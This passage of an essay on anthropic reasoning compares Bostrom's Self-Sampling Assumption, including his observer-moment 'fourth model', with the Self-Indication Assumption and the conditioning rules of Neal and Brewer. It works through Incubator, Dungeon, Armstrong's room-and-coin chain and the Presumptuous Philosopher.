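In another version, Adam wants a deer without having to hunt. He and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, and their method of conceiving can't fail. The chance of such a deer appearing is ordinarily one in ten thousand. If a child would lead to two billion people, SSA makes Adam about 99.999% confident that the deer will come. The couple can apply the same trick to the past by resolving to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top of a deck that Adam has already shuffled.

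Bostrom denies that this commits SSA to magic. An outsider who knew the same facts, except "I am one of the first two humans", would still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. Adam's resolution is a sign to him that a deer will come, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but it doesn't cause one to appear. If he tried the scheme, he would almost certainly go hungry. Bostrom compares him to the prisoners in red cells, who lose their bets through bad luck rather than bad reasoning. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because Adam knows far more than the prisoners do and his two hypotheses imply different populations.

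Leslie rejects the advice to Eve for a different reason. He thinks SSA works smoothly only if the relevant future is already as good as determined. Bostrom disagrees, and adds that we can judge SSA by what it would recommend in a deterministic world. Leslie's condition also wouldn't obviously help with the card trick, since the deck is in a definite order before the couple make their plan.

Bostrom rejects the charge of magic but finds the advice to Eve and Adam deeply counterintuitive. That advice has the same structure as the first SSA answer to Incubator, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to reconsider that answer too.

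### Bostrom's fourth model

In the abstract of his thesis, Bostrom already promised a version of SSA that did not lead to the Doomsday argument. In the 2001 paper, however, he called it an open question whether a modified rule could avoid the strange results and still support all the legitimate uses of SSA. His fullest answer is in *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*.

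The first change is to sample observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life, instead of whole observers. Under Bostrom's Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if your present moment were a random sample from the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2, and is the only person who ever exists. At any time, he should be 2/3 confident that he is in Room 1. Bostrom says the arguments from Dungeon can be adapted to support this.

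The second change is to let the reference class vary from one moment to another. Bostrom returns to the two-room Incubator, with one hour of darkness followed by one hour of light, and treats each man's hour as a single observer-moment. There are two such moments if the coin landed tails and four if it landed heads. He puts the dark moments in one reference class and gives each kind of lit moment a class of its own. In the dark, a man's credence in heads is still 1/2. The fourth model differs from the original SSA answer once he sees a black beard, as the last row shows:

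| Reference class for a man who sees his black beard | Probability of his evidence if tails | Probability of his evidence if heads | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moments, dark and lit | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| All lit moments, with either beard | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Only lit moments with a black beard | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The middle row, which is not one of Bostrom's own models, shows that removing the dark moments alone doesn't change the answer. The credence returns to 1/2 only when the reference class also excludes the white-bearded man. Bostrom excludes him because he can deduce that the coin landed heads, which puts him in an importantly different state. The same reasoning applies to Eve's descendants, who know that she had a child. If they are not in her reference class, her early position is no longer evidence against pregnancy.

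The fourth model gives 1/2 both before and after the lights come on, a pair of answers that Bostrom had called incoherent. He now says that the earlier argument relied on the unstated premise that the man's only relevant change is to learn the colour of his beard. But the man also loses information. In the dark he could truthfully think "this is a moment at which I don't know my beard colour", and in the light he can't. The word "this" also refers to a different moment once the lights are on. His later credence therefore need not be the one he would have reached by adding "black beard" to what he knew before.

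This leaves the man open to a predictable loss. In the dark, he is still 2/3 confident of tails on the supposition that his beard is black. He should be willing to pay 67p for a ticket that pays £1 on tails, with a full refund if his beard turns out to be white. If he then sees a black beard, he values the ticket at only 50p and should be willing to sell it for that. Every black-bearded man who trades this way loses 17p, however the coin landed. Bostrom can say that the man has different information at the two moments and need not set the same price at both, but it is odd that he can expect this change of mind and yet can't call either price a mistake.

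Bostrom doesn't allow the reference class to shrink without limit. Suppose two theories each say that there are three men, all of whom know the colour of their own beards. On the first theory, two beards are black and one is white, and on the second, one is black and two are white. If the theories start out equally likely and you have a black beard, Bostrom thinks you should be 2/3 confident of the first. But if your class contains only moments that you can't tell apart from your own, your confidence stays at 1/2. A class that narrow would also prevent astronomers from using their measurement of 2.7 kelvin to choose between theories of a very large universe. The class must therefore include white-bearded men in this example, even though the fourth model excludes a white-bearded man from the class in Incubator. A reason for treating the cases differently is that a white beard doesn't reveal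 which theory is true in this example. But Bostrom has no exact definition of a relevant difference, and he openly uses the strange results in Eden as a reason to prefer a narrower class.

In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the book's final chapter, Bostrom uses this looseness to judge how rigorous an application is. The cosmological argument works with any reasonable class slightly wider than the narrowest one, whereas the Doomsday argument also needs the class to include many people in the distant future, who may have very different concerns and perhaps different kinds of minds. Bostrom concludes that nobody is rationally required to accept such a wide class. He doesn't forbid it either, because he expects some room for personal judgement to remain, as there is in choosing how probable a theory is before seeing any evidence. Someone who is content with the serpent's advice can therefore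 keep the universal class and its answer of 100/101 in Incubator.

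## Does the case favour SSA over its rivals?

Dungeon gives SSA no advantage over SIA, because both rules make a prisoner 90% confident that her cell is blue. They differ in how they spread probability over the people you might be. Suppose a possible world W has prior probability P(W) and contains N observers. Before you scale the results to add up to 1, each observer in W gets this weight:

- Under SSA: P(W) ÷ N
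- Under SIA: P(W)

In Dungeon, N is 100 on every hypothesis, so SSA divides every weight by the same number, which cancels when the weights are normalised. The two rules therefore agree in Dungeon. They also agree in Emeralds and Two Batches, where N is always 5,003.

According to the online reference entry *Self-Indication Assumption*, what people now call SIA is what Bostrom called the combination of SSA and SIA. Bostrom's original SIA only multiplies a world's prior by N, and SSA then divides the result by N, which leaves P(W). In his terms, then, Dungeon supports a step that both sides accept, treating the observers within a world alike. They disagree about whether a world with more observers should first get a higher probability.

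This matters in Bostrom's hundred-cell Incubator, where tails produces one person and heads produces a hundred.

| What you know | Credence in heads under SSA | Credence in heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the set-up | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| You are in cell 1 | 1/101 | 1/2 |

You might occupy any of 101 positions, one if the coin landed tails and a hundred if it landed heads. SIA gives each position a weight of 1/2, so your credence in heads is 100/101. When you see the number 1, only one position remains for each outcome, and your credence in heads returns to 1/2. Each rule therefore assigns about 99% credence to one outcome of a fair coin at one stage and 1/2 at the other.

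SIA also cancels the Doomsday argument. It first makes a total of 200 trillion humans a thousand times more probable relative to 200 billion, and your early birth rank then makes it a thousand times less probable. Your credence in the smaller total therefore returns to its starting value of 5%. For the same reason, Adam should expect a deer only as often as deer usually appear.

Unlike SSA, SIA also doesn't depend on the choice of reference class. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) shows why. Let C be the number of observers in your reference class in world W, and D the number who have exactly your evidence. SSA weights W by P(W) × D/C. SIA multiplies this by C, leaving P(W) × D. If heads fills cells 2 to 100 with chimpanzees who could not share your evidence, SIA gives heads 1/2 whether or not you count the chimpanzees as observers.

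### From killing people to never creating them

Around 2009, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, offered an argument for SIA that starts from a near copy of Dungeon and changes it in small steps:

- A: Experimenters create a hundred people in a hundred rooms. One room has a door that is red on the outside, and the other ninety-nine have blue ones. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing this.
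- B: An hour later, the experimenters announce that they will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will kill the person behind the red door, and if it lands tails, they will kill everyone behind a blue door. They then announce that they have done it, and you are alive.
- C: As in B, but they toss the coin before creating anyone.
- D: As in C, but you learn the rules only after the killing.
- E: As in C, but the victims die before waking up.
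- F: As in C, but the experimenters never create the people they would have killed.

In A, you should be 99% confident that your door is blue. Armstrong saw no reason to change this answer at any later step. In F, heads produces ninety-nine people behind blue doors and tails produces one person behind a red door. If you are 99% confident of blue, you must therefore be 99% confident of heads, which is SIA's answer, whereas SSA gives heads 50%.

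One reader objected that the answer already falls to 50% in B. The coin is fair, every survivor of heads has a blue door, and the only survivor of tails has a red one. But this leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 after you learn that you are alive. Ninety-nine people survive heads and only one survives tails, so your survival is strong evidence of heads. It isn't evidence about your door, because people behind either colour had an even chance of dying:

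P(red | you survive) = (0.01 × 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.01

Someone who uses SSA must leave the chain somewhere, and the reference class determines where. If nobody else exists, the answer first drops to 50% at these steps:

| Who or what is in the reference class | First step at which SSA gives 50% |
|---|---|
| Only moments at which someone knows they survived | B |
| Everyone who ever knows the rules | D |
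| Everyone who is ever awake | E |
| Everyone the experimenters create | F |

Some readers resisted the move from C to D, so Armstrong inserted two more steps. In the first, the victims hear the rules before they die. In the second, they hear that they will die and only then hear the rules. These smaller steps make it harder to justify putting the break in any one place, but they don't remove it.

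With the widest reference class, the credence in blue under SSA drops from 99% for a survivor in E to 50% for a person in F. A defender of SSA can say that you might have been one of the people who died in their sleep, since they were real, but not one of the people who never existed. That distinction is principled, but it is odd that it should matter so much when the survivor in E and the person in F have the same experiences and know the same chances.

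SSA's answer in F also depends on people elsewhere. If a million of them belong to your reference class however the coin lands, you are about ninety-nine times more likely to find yourself in one of the rooms on heads than on tails, so SSA again gives heads a probability of about 99%. Bostrom describes the same effect on a larger scale in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the seventh chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. If you knew the universe held a million civilizations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion each, SSA would make you expect to belong to a large one. Your early birth rank would exactly cancel this expectation, so the Doomsday argument would have no effect.

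Armstrong later stopped looking for the right probabilities and asked what people in these cases should do. In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), he argues that the answer depends on whether they are selfish or altruistic. In Incubator, suppose everyone in the dark can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. If they want the highest expected total winnings, they should pay up to 100/101 of a pound, because heads would produce a hundred winners and tails only one loser. If they want the highest expected average winnings, they should pay up to 50p. The first group bets as if using SIA and the second as if using SSA, although the two groups may agree about every fact.

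This also explains why betting can't settle the dispute. If everyone in a thousand incubators guessed heads, about 99% of the people would be right, but the guess would be wrong in about half of the incubators. Armstrong presents the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains, not as the ideal theory of decision. It can therefore be used to work out what the occupants should pay for a bet, but it doesn't settle what they should believe about the coin.

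### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a story set in 2100, when physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. Both describe a finite universe, but the first implies a trillion trillion observers and the second a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists consider the theories equally plausible and are about to run a simple experiment that will decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely.

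The philosopher applies SIA exactly as one would in Incubator before seeing the cell number. Bostrom sees no relevant difference between the cases, so anyone who rejects the philosopher's argument should reject SIA in Incubator too. He also considers a wheel of fortune with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a million people instead of one. Under SIA, a person who knows only this setup should be 99.9% confident that the unlikely result occurred. If one of the theories describes an infinite universe with infinitely many observers, SIA gives it a probability of 1, however much evidence there is for a finite universe.

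Bostrom also explains where he thinks SIA goes wrong. It would be correct, he argues, if a messenger had picked one possible observer at random, checked whether that observer existed, and reported back to you. Your own case is different because the messenger could have reported that the observer didn't exist, but you could never have discovered that *you* didn't exist. Bostrom concludes that you should think of yourself as drawn from the observers who actually exist. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few*, also finds the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive.

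This diagnosis is weaker than it seems. In step B of Armstrong's chain, you could never have discovered that you were dead, yet your survival is still evidence about the coin. Something else must distinguish survival from existence, perhaps that a survivor existed beforehand and could assess the risk.

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A Stranger Priority*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that SIA is the better rule and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. One argument is that SSA is just as presumptuous. Suppose both theories put Earth at the centre of a finite sphere, but the second theory's sphere is much larger and has many more inhabitants, and the extra inhabitants all know that they are not at the centre. SIA is neutral between the theories, because you could not be one of the extra people. But if they are in your reference class, SSA makes you almost certain that the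 universe is the smaller one, so a defender of SSA would tell the physicists to cancel their experiment.

Carlsmith also challenges the assumption that you would have existed whichever way the coin landed. Suppose heads creates a million people, including Alice and Bob, and tails creates only one. If the coin lands heads, Alice and Bob may each reason that they would also have existed on tails, but they can't both have been the only person. A defender of SSA can answer that, given that Alice exists, she is the one person created if the coin in fact landed tails, and that this isn't a claim about what would have happened had it landed differently. Carlsmith considers this answer open to further argument.

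Carlsmith also notes that nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone who gives SSA a 10% chance of being right would have about 5% credence in the smaller universe, easily enough to justify a cheap experiment. This uncertainty keeps the philosopher from behaving absurdly, but SIA itself still assigns odds of a trillion to one in favour of the larger universe.

In an earlier online essay, *SIA > SSA, part 4*, Carlsmith (2021) compares the case to a dispute in population ethics. If we judge populations by adding up everyone's wellbeing, a large enough population of barely happy people is better than a smaller one of very happy people. Some philosophers accept this because the alternatives seem worse, and Carlsmith suggests that the philosopher's conclusion may likewise be worth accepting for the sake of a simple theory. He admits that infinite worlds are a serious problem for SIA. It makes you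 certain that you live in one, but gives no clear way to compare a world where infinitely many copies of you are created with a world where infinitely many are created and then infinitely many more.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, published in *Synthese* in 2024, goes further and argues that every alternative to SIA leads to something like the Doomsday argument. Suppose Adam doesn't yet know who he is, and thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that the first human has enough to bring the total to 10 billion people. If he then learns that he is the first human, the serpent's reasoning applies to him, and he must expect to have no descendants unless he had already favoured the larger population because he exists. This holds even if God will give him billions of descendants unless twenty coins all land heads, so he must be confident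 that all twenty will.

The paper's direct reply to the Presumptuous Philosopher rests on the difference between past and future. Under SIA, you can infer that an unlikely event happened long ago because it would have led to more people existing. Historians also infer unlikely past events, such as Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, from present evidence. But SIA doesn't make Adam confident about coins that God has yet to toss, because his early position, which is less likely in a larger population, cancels the extra weight SIA gives to that population. The reply works for Adam, who knows his position, but the inference about the past remains just as extreme, and that is what most people who dislike the philosopher's argument object to.

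The paper also makes the same complaint against SSA. Suppose archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of people like us lived in prehistory. Someone using SSA would have to doubt the evidence, since it would be surprising to live so late if most people had lived long ago.

The paper's most interesting argument involves a googolplex of eggs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. If you hatch, it seems reasonable to favour the first hypothesis, because your egg was much more likely to hatch if they all did. This would be clearly correct if everyone had spent a few seconds inside their egg considering the odds. The paper argues that those few seconds can't matter, and that the philosopher is in the same position as someone who hatches without them.

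A defender of SSA can resist both moves. If people think inside their eggs, the unhatched people are observers too and may belong to the reference class, as the sleeping victims did in step E. The eggs also provide a definite list of candidates, each of which either hatches or doesn't. The physicists' theories provide no such list, unless we suppose that possible people are already waiting for a chance to exist.

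### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal accepts many of SIA's answers but rejects both SIA and SSA as ad hoc. In his alternative, full non-indexical conditioning, you update on the fact that someone in the world has exactly your memories, but not on the fact that this person is you.

In Dungeon, suppose each cell has the same tiny probability, ε, of holding a person with Geraldine Truman's memories. The probability that such a person is in a blue cell is then 90ε, and in a red cell 10ε, so Geraldine should be 90% confident of blue. Her uncertainty is about what the world contains, and she doesn't need to regard herself as a random observer, but she must assume that ε is the same for every cell, which is a form of indifference.

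Similar reasoning gives SIA's answers in Incubator. A person with your memories has a hundred chances to exist on heads and one on tails, so in the dark you should be 100/101 confident of heads. Once your memories include the number 1, a person with those memories has one chance to exist on either outcome, so your credence should fall to 1/2.

The answers from Neal's rule change if the prisoners are exact duplicates. In Dungeon, it is then certain that someone with your memories is in a blue cell and that someone with your memories is in a red one. Neal's rule gives no credence for which of them is you, because it excludes that question. In Incubator, duplicates in the dark would have a credence of 1/2 in heads, since somebody with their memories exists either way. Seeing the number 1 would leave this at 1/2. Bostrom had called this pair of answers incoherent.

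Neal avoids this problem by assuming that exact duplicates don't exist. Even two awakenings in the same room would differ slightly, for instance in whether a fly on the wall was crawling up or down. He estimates that a human brain has at least 2 to the power of 100 billion possible sets of memories, while the observable universe would contain only about 10^42 observers on generous assumptions. The assumption that there are no duplicates is reasonable for practical inference, but it prevents his rule from justifying 90% in the version of Dungeon that troubles Adlam most.

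Neal's best case against SSA involves no amnesia or duplicates. A sailor visits women in two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. On heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has never read. You are his child, and you don't know which city that is. Your mother was certain to have a child if the coin landed tails and had an even chance if it landed heads, so she should be 1/3 confident of heads. You have the same information and no apparent reason to disagree with her. But under SSA, with the sailor's children as the reference class, you should be 1/2 confident. If you both then learn that the guidebook lists your city first, your mother's credence rises to 1/2 and yours to 2/3.

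You can avoid the disagreement by including both mothers, or all humans, in the reference class. With a large enough class, SSA gives nearly the same answers as SIA. The example is therefore a serious problem for SSA with a narrow class, though it again has a definite list of possible parents, the two women.

Neal draws a related distinction in cosmology. On one astronomical theory, planets like Earth can form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. Suppose that region is 5% of the possible locations, and the theory starts at even odds against one that allows planets everywhere. SIA lowers the narrow-region theory's probability to 1/21, and learning that the Sun is in the region brings it back to 1/2. Under SSA, the same discovery raises the probability from 1/2 to 20/21. Neal thinks favouring theories with more observers, as SIA does, may well be justified when the theories disagree about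 how densely observers fill the same space. When they disagree about the size of the universe, as in one version of the Presumptuous Philosopher, he thinks the thought experiment supports no clear conclusion.

### Adding the sampling step back

Brewer and colleagues think Neal leaves out part of the evidence. Their method, full indexical conditioning, multiplies the probability that a person with Alice's memories exists by the probability that, given this, Alice is the one selected from all observers:

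P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

If there are N observers and Alice doesn't know her position, this is approximately Nε × 1/N = ε, so the population size cancels. In Dungeon, the blue cells contribute 90ε × 1/100 and the red cells 10ε × 1/100, so the answer is still 90%. In Incubator, the method gives tails a probability of 1/2 while Alice is in the dark and 100/101 after she sees the number 1, as SSA does. Two methods that start from the same memories and give the same answer in Dungeon therefore give different answers in Incubator.

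Brewer and colleagues add the sampling step to avoid the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion. Suppose Alice has no idea how often life begins on habitable planets and spreads her credence over many orders of magnitude. If she uses only Neal's existence term, her own existence makes her 99.9% confident that life begins on more than one such planet in a thousand. If she also includes the sampling term, she can rule out only rates so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere.

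The drawback of SSA is that it leads to the Doomsday argument. Neal imagines someone alone on South Georgia who learns that an asteroid will kill everyone, and that the shock wave will reach the island last. Doomsday reasoning implies that this person should begin to suspect that fewer humans have lived than history suggests. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference in principle, but reply that such a person would have overwhelming other evidence about the past, and that any statistical method misleads people who happen to receive unusual data.

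They also claim that any reference class large enough for the question gives the same substantive conclusions. Their example is Alice's birth in Wales. The Welsh fraction of the world's population equals the Welsh fraction of the United Kingdom multiplied by the United Kingdom's fraction of the world, so a larger class only adds another unknown fraction. This works for questions about proportions, but the question in Incubator is about a coin toss. If heads would put chimpanzees in the other ninety-nine cells, Alice's credence in tails after she sees the number 1 depends on whether the chimpanzees count as observers, however she describes the population.

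### Accepting Dungeon and going no further

One can also accept 90% as ordinary probability and deny that it supports any general rule about observers. On this view, Dungeon is like rolling a die. The cells are mutually exclusive outcomes, and nothing you know favours any of them. The same holds if one clone is in California and another is in Paris, and you don't know which you are. You should be 50% confident of each, and you would give the same answer if the other location were empty. Calling this "self-locating evidence" wrongly suggests that it belongs with Incubator and the Doomsday argument.

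This view is right that success in the simple case doesn't guarantee success in the others. But it still needs a reason to give the hundred cells equal probability, so the objections from Norton and Adlam still apply. It also needs an account of what counts as one trial when the number of people varies. If each run of the incubator is a trial with one randomly chosen occupant, tails comes up in half of the trials, as SSA requires. If each occupant is a separate trial, tails accounts for only one in 101, as SIA requires. Someone who rejects both ways of counting can still say that the coin is fair, but they have no probability of being in cell 1 to use in Bayes' theorem when they see their cell number.
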